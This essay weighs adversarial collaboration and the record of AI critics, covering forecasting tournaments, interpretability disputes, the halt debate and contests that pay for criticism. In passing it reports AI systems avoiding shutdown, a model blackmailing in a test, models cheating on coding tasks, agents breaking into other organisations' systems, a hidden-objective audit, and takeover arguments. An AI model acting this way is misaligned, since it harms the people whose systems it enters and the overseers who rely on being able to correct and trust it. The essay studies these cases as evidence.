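The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI, mainly safety researchers, and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. Many of the worried participants criticised how companies develop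 AI, and the sceptics criticised the case for alarm, but neither group had to propose a safer way to build AI.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each participant summarised their partner's view. In a final survey, both groups described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Some participants still felt that the other group had misunderstood them.

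The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was due in large part to the news. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would show by 2030 who was closer to the truth. The researchers chose a few dozen from about 250 ideas and asked for the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. They scored each crux by the expected change in someone's belief after learning the answer. They called this the value of information, although it measures a change in belief, not an improvement in a decision. For example, someone might put the probability of catastrophe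 at 20% and the probability that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that event would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%, the question scores about as well as the best ones did for the worried group.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
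|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Government requires testing before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

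The figures are group medians. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The question about evaluators, such as METR, was the best one for bringing the two sides together. For a typical pair, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so the questions explained very little of the disagreement. Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give themselves more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%.

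The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% probability to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this gap to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

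### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030 and have detailed conditions, so any comparison now is informal. The clearest surprise is in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Both groups had thought success with new mathematics was unlikely by 2030, though the sceptics gave it twice the probability the worried group did. But by their own forecasts, such success should hardly change anyone's view of the risk, and if anything the worried group expected it to make them slightly less worried.

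An earlier tournament by the same institute shows a similar pattern. Its superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up found that the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that occurred. This is a reason to trust the sceptics less on the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

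On another question, about evidence of misalignment, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 1%. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 looks like such evidence on METR's interpretation but not on LeCun's. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen that people who expect AI to be harmless would assume any "yes" to such a question was a technicality, while worried people would imagine something alarming. The incident doesn't settle the question about evaluators either, since breaking into a company is different from replicating and avoiding shutdown.

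The worried group gave an 80% probability to the government requiring tests before release. On a separate question about AI regulation, it gave 36% and the sceptics gave 50%. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Both groups underestimated something they considered unimportant to the risk, and the questions they considered important remain open or in dispute.

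### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. That same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued instead in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Some of the people behind the two works met at a workshop that July, spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

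That November, the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought them together and written the first draft, much like an arbiter. The statement lists eleven points of agreement, including that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous. The teams thought AI might outperform experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

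The two teams still disagreed about "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could create it in a laboratory, because they thought it would need feedback from the real world, which takes time. This disagreement is narrower than the popular picture of a quarrel over whether AI will develop quickly or slowly. Both teams planned to develop measurements that would show which future was approaching.

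Opponents can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how, within a year of the statement, OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 mathematical problems, mostly with a single prompt. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years before early 2029. A third party with a different view might have challenged it.

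The statement also didn't bring the two programmes together. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic", and Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, has explained why a middle ground is hard to find. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan also included more transparency, which the two teams had agreed on, but none of their eleven points called for a delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan instead called society's resilience the most neglected defence.

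Carlini's group completed the early steps of an adversarial collaboration by identifying where they disagreed, but did not run a test. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded predictions that cannot be tested yet. A developer and a critic could already run a full collaboration on a narrower subject, such as whether a safety benchmark measures what it should.

### Is a narrower disagreement worth the effort?

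Isch and colleagues collected the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None of the scholars reported that the results favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

Most respondents found adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project because they had to agree on every choice of method. But most rated the result above their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. These figures are probably too favorable, since everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and people whose projects collapsed in anger did not reply.

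Adversarial collaboration can take considerable time. If everyone in the AI risk project had worked their group's median hours, the total would have been about 1,200 hours. The Cogitate results appeared more than two years after Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023). *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes using AI to help with a dispute in psychology, which might eventually make the method less time-consuming.

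The value of an adversarial collaboration depends more on its readers than on its participants. The participants are often the last to change their minds because they have built careers on their views. A funder or regulator with no theory to defend can learn more from the same result. Suppose a funder plans to spend $10 million on an alignment method that a critic considers useless, and a joint test would cost $200,000. The test pays for itself if it has at least a 2% chance of preventing a wasted grant. If a dispute affects nobody's decisions, an exchange of articles is much cheaper.

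People who narrow a disagreement also learn what to measure. The sceptics in the AI risk project distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said they would raise their estimates about tenfold if evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown. Someone who wants to persuade them should therefore support such evaluations instead of writing another argument. This only helps if somebody goes back to the forecasters when the results arrive.

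### Disputes that a joint test can't settle

A test can show whether a method achieves an aim, but not whether the aim is a good one. Developers and critics could agree on how well a model follows its constitution and still disagree about who should have written it. Some calls for a halt also depend on how much danger is acceptable, which isn't a factual question, though the level of danger may be. One sceptic in the AI risk project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone with this view can agree with the worried group about what to do without agreeing on the probabilities.

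Some factual claims, such as predictions of existential catastrophe, can't be tested until it is too late. Both sides therefore have to rely on earlier signs, and they may disagree about what those signs mean. A single probability may also hide a critic's point. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A critic whose point is that nobody knows how many stars there are can't express it with one number. An arbiter could let that critic record a range, though a wide range is hard to prove wrong.

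The need for agreement can also weaken a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that when every theory has to make a prediction, researchers may settle for one that is peripheral to the theories. An AI critic might likewise have to give up their most important objection to get a test the developer accepts.

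Finally, either side can refuse to collaborate. Mellers and colleagues hoped that scholars would feel obliged to accept such offers, but an AI company has little reason to risk an embarrassing result, and it controls the model that the critic wants to test. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading proponents decline. That could work for a published method or a model with downloadable weights. If a company keeps its model private, the critic can only publish the proposed test and a prediction. Readers should not hold the missing result against a critic who offered to collaborate.

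## What AI critics who did not build have contributed

Few of AI's famous critics agreed on a test with the people they criticised, so judging their contributions means comparing their claims with what happened afterwards and looking for evidence that anyone acted on those claims.

### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Leading AI programs then followed explicit rules for handling symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that an expert sees what matters in a situation without working through a list of facts, and that nobody could write down everything this skill involves. He concluded that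 early successes on simple problems would not lead to general intelligence.

Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. The ten years Simon had allowed passed without a computer becoming chess champion or proving an important theorem. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense through millions of handwritten rules, never became the general reasoner its founder hoped for. But Dreyfus also thought that a machine would need something like a human body and human concerns to understand language, and in 1992 he extended his doubts to neural networks. Those doubts have held up poorly, because language models are neural networks without bodies, yet they can discuss almost any subject. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. Simon's prediction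 was decades too early, but he was closer than Dreyfus to being right about what machines would eventually do.

Dreyfus never developed a rival system, and MIT researchers enjoyed pointing out in 1967 that he had lost to one of their chess programs. But a few people listened to him, including Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired programs in symbolic AI. Winograd came to doubt the approach partly through talking with Dreyfus, and turned to studying how people use computers. Rodney Brooks seemed to put Dreyfus's criticism into practice by building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning with symbols. Brooks wrote in 1991 that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's favourite philosophers, but came purely from engineering. If so, Dreyfus may have been right about where the field should go without influencing Brooks's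 work.

### A proof about perceptrons

In 1988 Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that neural networks deserved another chance. Like many others, they partly blamed a book for the years of neglect. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved limits on a simple kind of network. In the smallest example, a unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

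w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and θ is a threshold. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is on. With both inputs off, the sum is 0, so θ can't be negative. Each weight has to exceed θ, because either input alone should be enough. The two weights together then exceed 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids the mistake.

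Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can compute whether an odd number of points in an image are lit only if at least one of its detectors receives input from every point. Their 1969 theorems still hold, but they also conjectured, wrongly, that networks with more layers would prove "sterile". By 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised a method for training such networks, and today's language models developed from them.

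It is hard to establish how much harm the book did. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that several groups had already run into the problem of training more layers and were losing interest before the book appeared. The proof may have given funders a respectable reason for a decision they were going to make anyway.

Minsky and Papert were builders themselves. They led a laboratory that worked on symbolic AI, and Papert later admitted that the book was motivated partly by hostility and by a worry that network research was wasting money. If *Perceptrons* did divert the field, the damage came from rival builders, and requiring critics to build an alternative would not have prevented it.

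Proofs of limits can also help builders. When a theorem states its assumptions exactly, builders can see which one to change. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers, the networks behind language models, have trouble with the same odd-or-even problem on long inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed that transformers can compute more if they write out intermediate steps.

### Stochastic parrots

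*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, argued that training language models used a great deal of energy and money. It also argued that the training data, mostly text from the internet, overrepresented some groups and contained prejudices that nobody could check for at that scale. According to the paper, the models strung words together based on how words had occurred in that data, without reference to meaning, so readers would see understanding where there was none.

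The paper recommended curating and documenting data, reporting energy use, and weighing the risks before building a model. Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had already helped develop standard formats for documenting datasets and models. This work went beyond criticism, though it did not offer another way to build a language model.

Google, where Gebru worked, asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in December 2020. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Companies went on to build far larger models. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to document energy use. These requirements resemble what the paper asked for, though many other people were asking for them too.

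Later research has supported the warning about prejudice. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same content in African American English and in standard English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often recommended convicting them. Training on human preferences had removed openly racist statements but not this bias against the dialect's speakers.

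The claim about meaning is harder to assess. If it implied that language models could only produce plausible rearrangements of what people had already written, the mathematics of 2026 refutes it. If it meant that nothing a model does with text could ever count as understanding, no result would refute it, and developers and regulators can do little with it. More recently, Bender (2026) has argued in *Artificial Intelligence*, as Luccioni and LaCroix do, that the term "AI" names nothing coherent, and has traced how people have used the idea to allocate resources. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

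A memorable phrase can also discourage people from looking at new evidence. Kagan-Kans quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. One paper can't have caused that, but the phrase "stochastic parrot" made it easier to believe there was nothing to discuss.

### How Marcus's predictions turned out

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the critique behind his dispute with LeCun, lists ten problems with deep learning. He wrote, for example, that it needs too much data, copes badly with open-ended inference and gives answers that people can't fully trust. He proposed combining it with symbolic methods. In March 2022 he published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall, because ChatGPT appeared that November.

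A few months before ChatGPT, Marcus had made a more useful kind of claim when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that human-level AI would not arrive by 2029. He named five things he expected AI to be unable to do. One was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer could check, and by late 2026 that prediction looks bad. According to Mowshowitz, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Another of the five, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, seems much further off.

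Marcus can reply that Lean is a symbolic system, so the proof came from the kind of hybrid he had recommended. That is a fair point about the architecture, but his forecast was still wrong, and the use of Lean doesn't show that developers were following his advice. They had their own reason to use it, since Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

His financial predictions have done better. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, recalls warning in 2023 that because every company was following the same path, OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to find. He says all this has happened, and adds that one family of Claude models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He was, however, choosing which of his own predictions to assess. An investor could have used the 2023 warning, but we can learn much less from it about whether the technology works,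 because competition can make a useful product cheap.

In another post, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fraud, fake pornography and a wave of hacking in October 2026 as harms, but grants that the effects on jobs have been milder than some people expected. Plenty of people still want his opinion, despite LeCun's challenge in 2018. On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump, Marcus discussed AI safeguards in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

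### What changed minds about interpretability

The best-documented dispute involving critics of alignment research is over interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on LessWrong. He reviewed the arguments that interpretability would make AI safer and found most of them weak. He doubted that it would catch a deceptive model in time, warned that it might help companies make models more capable, and thought too many junior researchers were choosing it. He named other kinds of research he considered more promising, but did not develop a rival method in the post. Earlier that year, Stephen Casper had argued that researchers should test interpretability tools on practical tasks and compare them with simpler methods.

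Despite Segerie's post, many researchers then took up sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item stands for a concept people can recognise. In July 2024, nearly a year after the post, Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

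In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had compared them with linear probes for detecting users' harmful intentions from a model's internal activity. Linear probing is an old, simple method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the activity. The probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Detectors built from the autoencoders did worse, and retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Two months earlier, Stanford researchers had published AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple methods.

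Experiments seem to have influenced DeepMind's researchers more than arguments did. The researchers expanded the work after Segerie's criticism and cut it back soon after their own comparison. But that comparison was the kind of test Casper had called for, and someone has to think a method might be useless before testing whether it is. Critics may have made the test seem more urgent, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

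Segerie's main argument was also broader than DeepMind's experiment, which tested one tool on one task. He doubted that interpretability would make AI safe even if it worked. In the same month Anthropic reported an exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching the training data did too, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. DeepMind's team kept working on interpretability, and in December 2025 it said it would concentrate on problems where it could measure progress instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

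### The call to halt AI development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that current training methods give an AI unpredictable preferences that are very unlikely to match human ones. A superintelligent AI, one much more capable than people, would then kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants. Developers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to do this, but the ideas have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban, with monitoring of the computer chips needed for training. The institute had spent years on its own alignment theory before deciding that such research was unlikely to succeed in time, so both men know what building an alternative involves.

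Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AI that exists now. The book's online appendix lists worrying behaviour, such as a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that cheated on programming tasks. They reply that people do these things too, so the list fits a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. They also reject the book's comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through a small genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network, so developers should have much better control over the result. They add that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, which gives people time to correct mistakes.

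*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but not that it is nearly certain. It proposes that people train an AI to reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take an expert a year. This AI would help align a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same in turn, so no system would have to align one far more capable than itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book it responds to, counters that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. One commenter compared the optimists to someone who treats the last digit of 139! as a matter of chance, when it has to be 0 because 139! is a multiple of 10. The comparison shows that someone may be uncertain about a question that others have settled, but it supports the book only if the book's argument is as conclusive as the arithmetic.

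Events since then have not settled the dispute. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Barnett and colleagues had written that each generation of models was becoming more controllable, so these intrusions are some evidence against their view. But they had also named reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as a realistic risk, and an agent that breaks in to finish its task is closer to reward hacking than to an AI with alien goals. Neither side had said beforehand how likely such incidents would be if its theory were true.

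Asking Yudkowsky and Soares for a safer design would miss their point, but people can fairly ask them how governments would detect a secret project or when a ban would end. Their book may also have made some people take the danger less seriously. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* raises the concern that the institute's overconfidence has damaged the credibility of the whole issue.

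### The shift of 2026

On 12 September 2026, about a year after the book appeared, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development should slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's plan falls far short of a halt. It would give outside evaluators permanent access to the companies, with badges and laptops, and would have governments eventually agree on a "speed limit" for AI that can build improved versions of itself. He compared such an agreement to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles.

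At the World Economic Forum in January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured a slower pace of AI development but doubted that countries could agree on one, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI research. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

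People who followed these events mostly credit incidents and insiders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* points to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, stayed at the company but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that these are "not outside critics".

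In November, after a METR report on how far AI was speeding up AI research, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, called for a pause and warned that AI might take over within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) connects the industry's anxiety with that kind of evidence and with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pachocki had proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

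The critics' arguments had been available for years, but the shift came when there were break-ins and measurements to support them. This suggests that the evidence caused most of the shift. The critics may still have contributed, since people may have recognised the incidents as warnings only because somebody had told them what to look for. The open letter of 2023 had also helped to make a pause a familiar idea. Sinha, who is sceptical of the alarm, counts at least one outbreak of it every year since that letter. Anyone who credits critics with the 2026 outbreak needs to explain why the earlier ones changed so little.

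Researchers' opinions may have changed too, but the surveys can't show by how much. In summer 2024, 54% of more than 4,200 AI researchers surveyed by University College London said AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% said the opposite (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The two surveys asked different questions, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive later.

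Action has lagged behind the statements. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit the evaluators, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. On 18 November, two months after Amodei asked for restraint, campaigners published the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing development until safeguards exist and banning superintelligence. More than two thirds of US voters agreed in a poll that Common Dreams covered. Of the available proposals, Sanders and Casar's is closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

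### Critics who found a research institute

Some critics reject both the rush to superintelligence and the call to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor became known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for existing products, and renamed it in September 2025 when they turned to AI's longer-term effects. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They say that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would sweep institutions aside, and so think mainly about slowing it down. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they agree that clinical trials would delay AI's cures, but argue that the next step is to ask how trials could become faster.

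The three apply a version of the alternative requirement to themselves. They plan to measure AI's effects, propose reforms and give AI agents long, messy research tasks, which makes them testers rather than builders of a rival model. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly on tasks where success is easy to check and to lag on open-ended ones. The year's AI results in mathematics fit that pattern, since a computer can check a proof. Repeating the tests with each new generation of models will show whether the gap is closing, and companies can use the results even if they disagree with everything else STABL publishes.

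### LeCun and Bengio as rival builders

LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and both have since set up organisations to develop something different. LeCun's record as a critic of language models is mixed. In January 2022 he said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even a future "GPT-5000". Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He has also argued that errors must accumulate. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

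(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong, a 10,000-word answer has about one chance in 22,000 of containing no errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never repair one. Current models check their work and go back to fix mistakes, and a 76,000-line proof would be impossible if those assumptions held.

His own approach has produced some results. In June 2025, before AMI existed, his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robots. It could plan the movements of a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This is evidence that world models can be useful, but it doesn't show that they will get further than language models.

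Bengio's criticism is about safety. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million, to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to guard against harm from another company's agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. The February 2025 paper that set out the idea is a research plan, and it leaves open whether anyone can make such a system capable enough to judge the agents it guards against.

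Neither has yet produced a replacement for the dominant approach. It is also hard to tell whether building has made people take their criticism more seriously, because both were among the most respected researchers in the field before they started. Governments had already chosen Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, and in September 2026 he was on a council that published a strategy for AI in Europe, as *Who Can Say No?* notes. The two differ most clearly in funding. AMI raised about 34 times as much as LawZero started with. Investors will fund a rival that might make a profit, so a critic who says AI is limited can more easily afford to build an alternative than one who says it is dangerous.

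### Why famous cases mislead

These critics are famous, which makes them a poor sample of critics who did not build. Suppose 200 people criticise various approaches without building anything, and 60 turn out to be right. If one in three of those who were right become famous, and one in fourteen of those who were wrong, there will be 20 famous critics who were right and 10 who were wrong. Two thirds of the famous critics will have been right, compared with 30% of all the critics. Fame can also favour critics who were wrong. Bender, Marcus and LeCun all bet against language models, which became the most successful approach in the history of AI, while people who correctly dismissed a forgotten method did not become famous for it.

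Critics may also have had the most influence in cases that few people remember. In 1966 a committee set up by US government agencies concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which then cut its support for the field. Neither the committee nor Lighthill had a rival system. They probably had influence more because funders had asked for their opinion than because of their arguments. The committee was right that useful machine translation was not close, but today it is free on any phone, and nobody knows whether it would have arrived sooner if the funding had continued.

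A better study would start with a random sample of criticisms published in a given year, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Judges who could not see the critics' names would then decide which claims had come true and, separately, whether each critic had offered an alternative.

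## Ways of paying for criticism

Funders who want criticism can commission a report, as they did from the machine translation committee and Lighthill. They can also offer prizes, pay for each error someone finds, publish criticism where it will help the critic's career, or support critics for years. These methods attract different people, and under several of them, critics earn more if they also suggest an improvement.

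### The effective altruism contest

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited anyone to criticise the movement for prizes of $1,000 to $20,000. The judges would ask how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. The organisers wrote that it was fine to only point out a fault, but "even better to be constructive". This preference is a mild form of the weight version of the alternative requirement.

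The judges received 341 entries and shared $120,000 among 31 of them. Alex Bates won the most, $25,000, for two essays about how GiveWell, which recommends charities, estimates what a donation achieves. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's model and suggested better ways to handle uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing a well-known forecast of when AI will transform the world. The judges wished her review had done more for people who must make decisions before anyone has a sound forecast. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for a critique of the whole movement, although the judges thought it weaker because it suggested no alternative.

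One judge suspected that the more an entry attacked the movement's foundations, the fewer practical recommendations it made, because both take a lot of work. If so, judges who prefer practical recommendations will mostly reward suggested fixes rather than attacks on the foundations. Mowshowitz raised a related worry in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but asked what kinds of criticism people would infer from the announcement would not be rewarded. The essay won $1,000, although many of the judges disagreed with it and all of them had a conflict of interest.

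The money came from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A judge recommended one essay that had not won a prize. It argued that relying on donors like him gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited them. FTX collapsed weeks after the results came out, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The essay was about conflicts of interest and did not predict the collapse or the fraud. The organisers had offered an extra $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course, but nobody won it. A user in *Prizes for EA Red Teaming* understood that the prizes had ended because FTX had paid for them.

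Contests are cheap for funders partly because most entrants work for nothing. The prizes came to about $350 per entry. If an average entry took 40 hours, the organisers paid less than $9 an hour for the work. People with secure jobs can more easily afford to enter on those terms.

### What changed GiveWell's grants

GiveWell ran its own contest, Change Our Mind, later in 2022. Entrants had to criticise its estimates and propose a change that could make a real difference to the results. This required them to offer an alternative, but one person could do it, because replacing a number in a spreadsheet is far easier than founding a rival charity. GiveWell received 49 qualifying entries and paid at least $500 for each. It paid out $119,500 in total, including a separate $20,000 for the critique that had inspired the contest.

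Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first place for their review of GiveWell's estimates for water chlorination. GiveWell expected the review to change its estimate for one programme by 5 to 10%. The other winner, Noah Haber, argued that a funder who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are too high, especially when they are uncertain. GiveWell thought this argument might change its general approach. More than a year later, one of its researchers admitted that GiveWell had not yet published the ranges of uncertainty it had promised. It still didn't plan to follow Haber's recommendation to base decisions on them, because it preferred to be sceptical about each number that went into an estimate.

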